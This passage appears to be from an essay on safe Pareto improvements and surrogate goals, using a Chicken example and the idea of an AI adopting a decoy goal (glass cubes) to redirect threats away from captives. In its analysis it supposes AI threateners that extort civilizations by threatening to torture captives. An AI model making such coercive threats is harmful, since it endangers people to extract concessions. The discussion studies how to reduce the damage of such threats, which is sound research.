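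*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. If both drivers dare, each loses 9. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other 1. The second driver can also concede, but would never do so, because conceding gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing.

Before they play, the drivers commit to a substitute game. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the two papers together determine what the drivers really do. If only the first writes "dare", for instance, the second concedes, and the first keeps 5 of the 8 units and gives the second 3. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether both really dare or both really swerve, and each loses 2 on average.

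Every payoff *v* in the original game thus becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. This keeps the strategic situation the same, so the drivers should choose as they would have before. They clash as often as before, but a clash now gives each driver an average payoff of −2 instead of −9.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several versions of this method on randomly generated games. When players could pay each other, improvements were available more often and were larger than with earlier methods. Civilizations that can never meet can't use this version, because they can't sign a joint commitment, pay each other or hold a shared lottery.

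A *surrogate goal* is a safe Pareto improvement that a target can set up alone, although it works only if the threatener responds to it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes an agent that designs its successor to care about something new, slightly more than about the agent's own goal, so that threats are aimed at the new thing. For example, a civilization could build its AI to hate a certain kind of glass cube existing about as much as it hates the torture of captives. If making cubes takes slightly fewer resources than harming captives, and the target responds to both threats in the same way, the threatener does better by threatening to make cubes. It demands as much as before and misjudges refusers as often, so *f* stays the same, but when a threat fails, it makes cubes instead of harming captives.

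*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) contrasts this with a commitment never to give in. A surrogate goal doesn't harm the threatener, and its adopter doesn't have to work out which side has the stronger bargaining position. The paper mainly considers agents that respond the same way to threats against either goal, but its methods can also make an agent give in less often to threats against the original goal. A civilization could use such a variant to encourage threateners to target glass cubes instead of captives. But a threatener might ignore the surrogate, perhaps out of incompetence. The civilization would then refuse a threat it would otherwise have given in to, and the captives would suffer.

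The threatener also has to know about the surrogate goal and believe it is real. DiGiovanni's work concerns AIs that may be able to inspect each other's commitments. Some existing results require each side to verify precisely how the other would have behaved if the commitments had been different. He hopes surrogate goals require less verification, since it might be enough for the other side to verify that the agent's goals have changed. A distant threatener can't verify even that, so it has to infer that the target adopted a surrogate goal and work out which one.

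An AI that modelled a civilization closely enough to learn about its glass cubes would probably also learn whether it refuses threats. Surrogate goals would do the most good against an AI that threatens everyone because it loses little when a threat fails, but such an AI has little reason to study any one target. Without studying its targets, it would threaten a surrogate only if it expected many civilizations to choose the same one. That seems unlikely, because a good surrogate is something that matters to nobody, and there are endless such things.

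In the example with *C* at 10, the AI gains 10.2 units per target by threatening everyone's captives. If cubes cost it nothing to make, it would gain more by threatening to make cubes once just over half of the payers had adopted that surrogate. If cubes cost 9.99 units, more than 99.9% of the payers would need to have adopted it.

DiGiovanni recognizes that a threatener takes a risk by relying on a surrogate it can't be sure of, and suggests that a target could compensate it by choosing a surrogate that costs less to threaten. But if that cost is very low, the AI could make threats it would never have made otherwise. When *C* is 500, an AI without a predictor threatens nobody. If all the payers had adopted cubes as their surrogate and the AI could threaten cubes at a cost of 10, it would threaten everyone, and 200 payers who had been safe would lose 1,000 units each. Adopting the surrogate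 would then no longer be a safe improvement.

DiGiovanni discusses a related worry, that agents might make higher demands because they expect failure to do less damage. One remedy he considers is for each agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part. It is hard to see how a civilization could know that an AI it can never observe had done this.

Timing may also matter, because DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. He expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he isn't confident enough to leave it to them, because early AIs or their developers could rule out the option by mistake. For instance, developers might forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then kill everyone who could give it. A threatener can make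 the same kind of mistake by committing to harm captives whenever a demand fails. It would then have to harm them even if it later learned that every civilization it threatened would have responded just as well to threats involving glass cubes.
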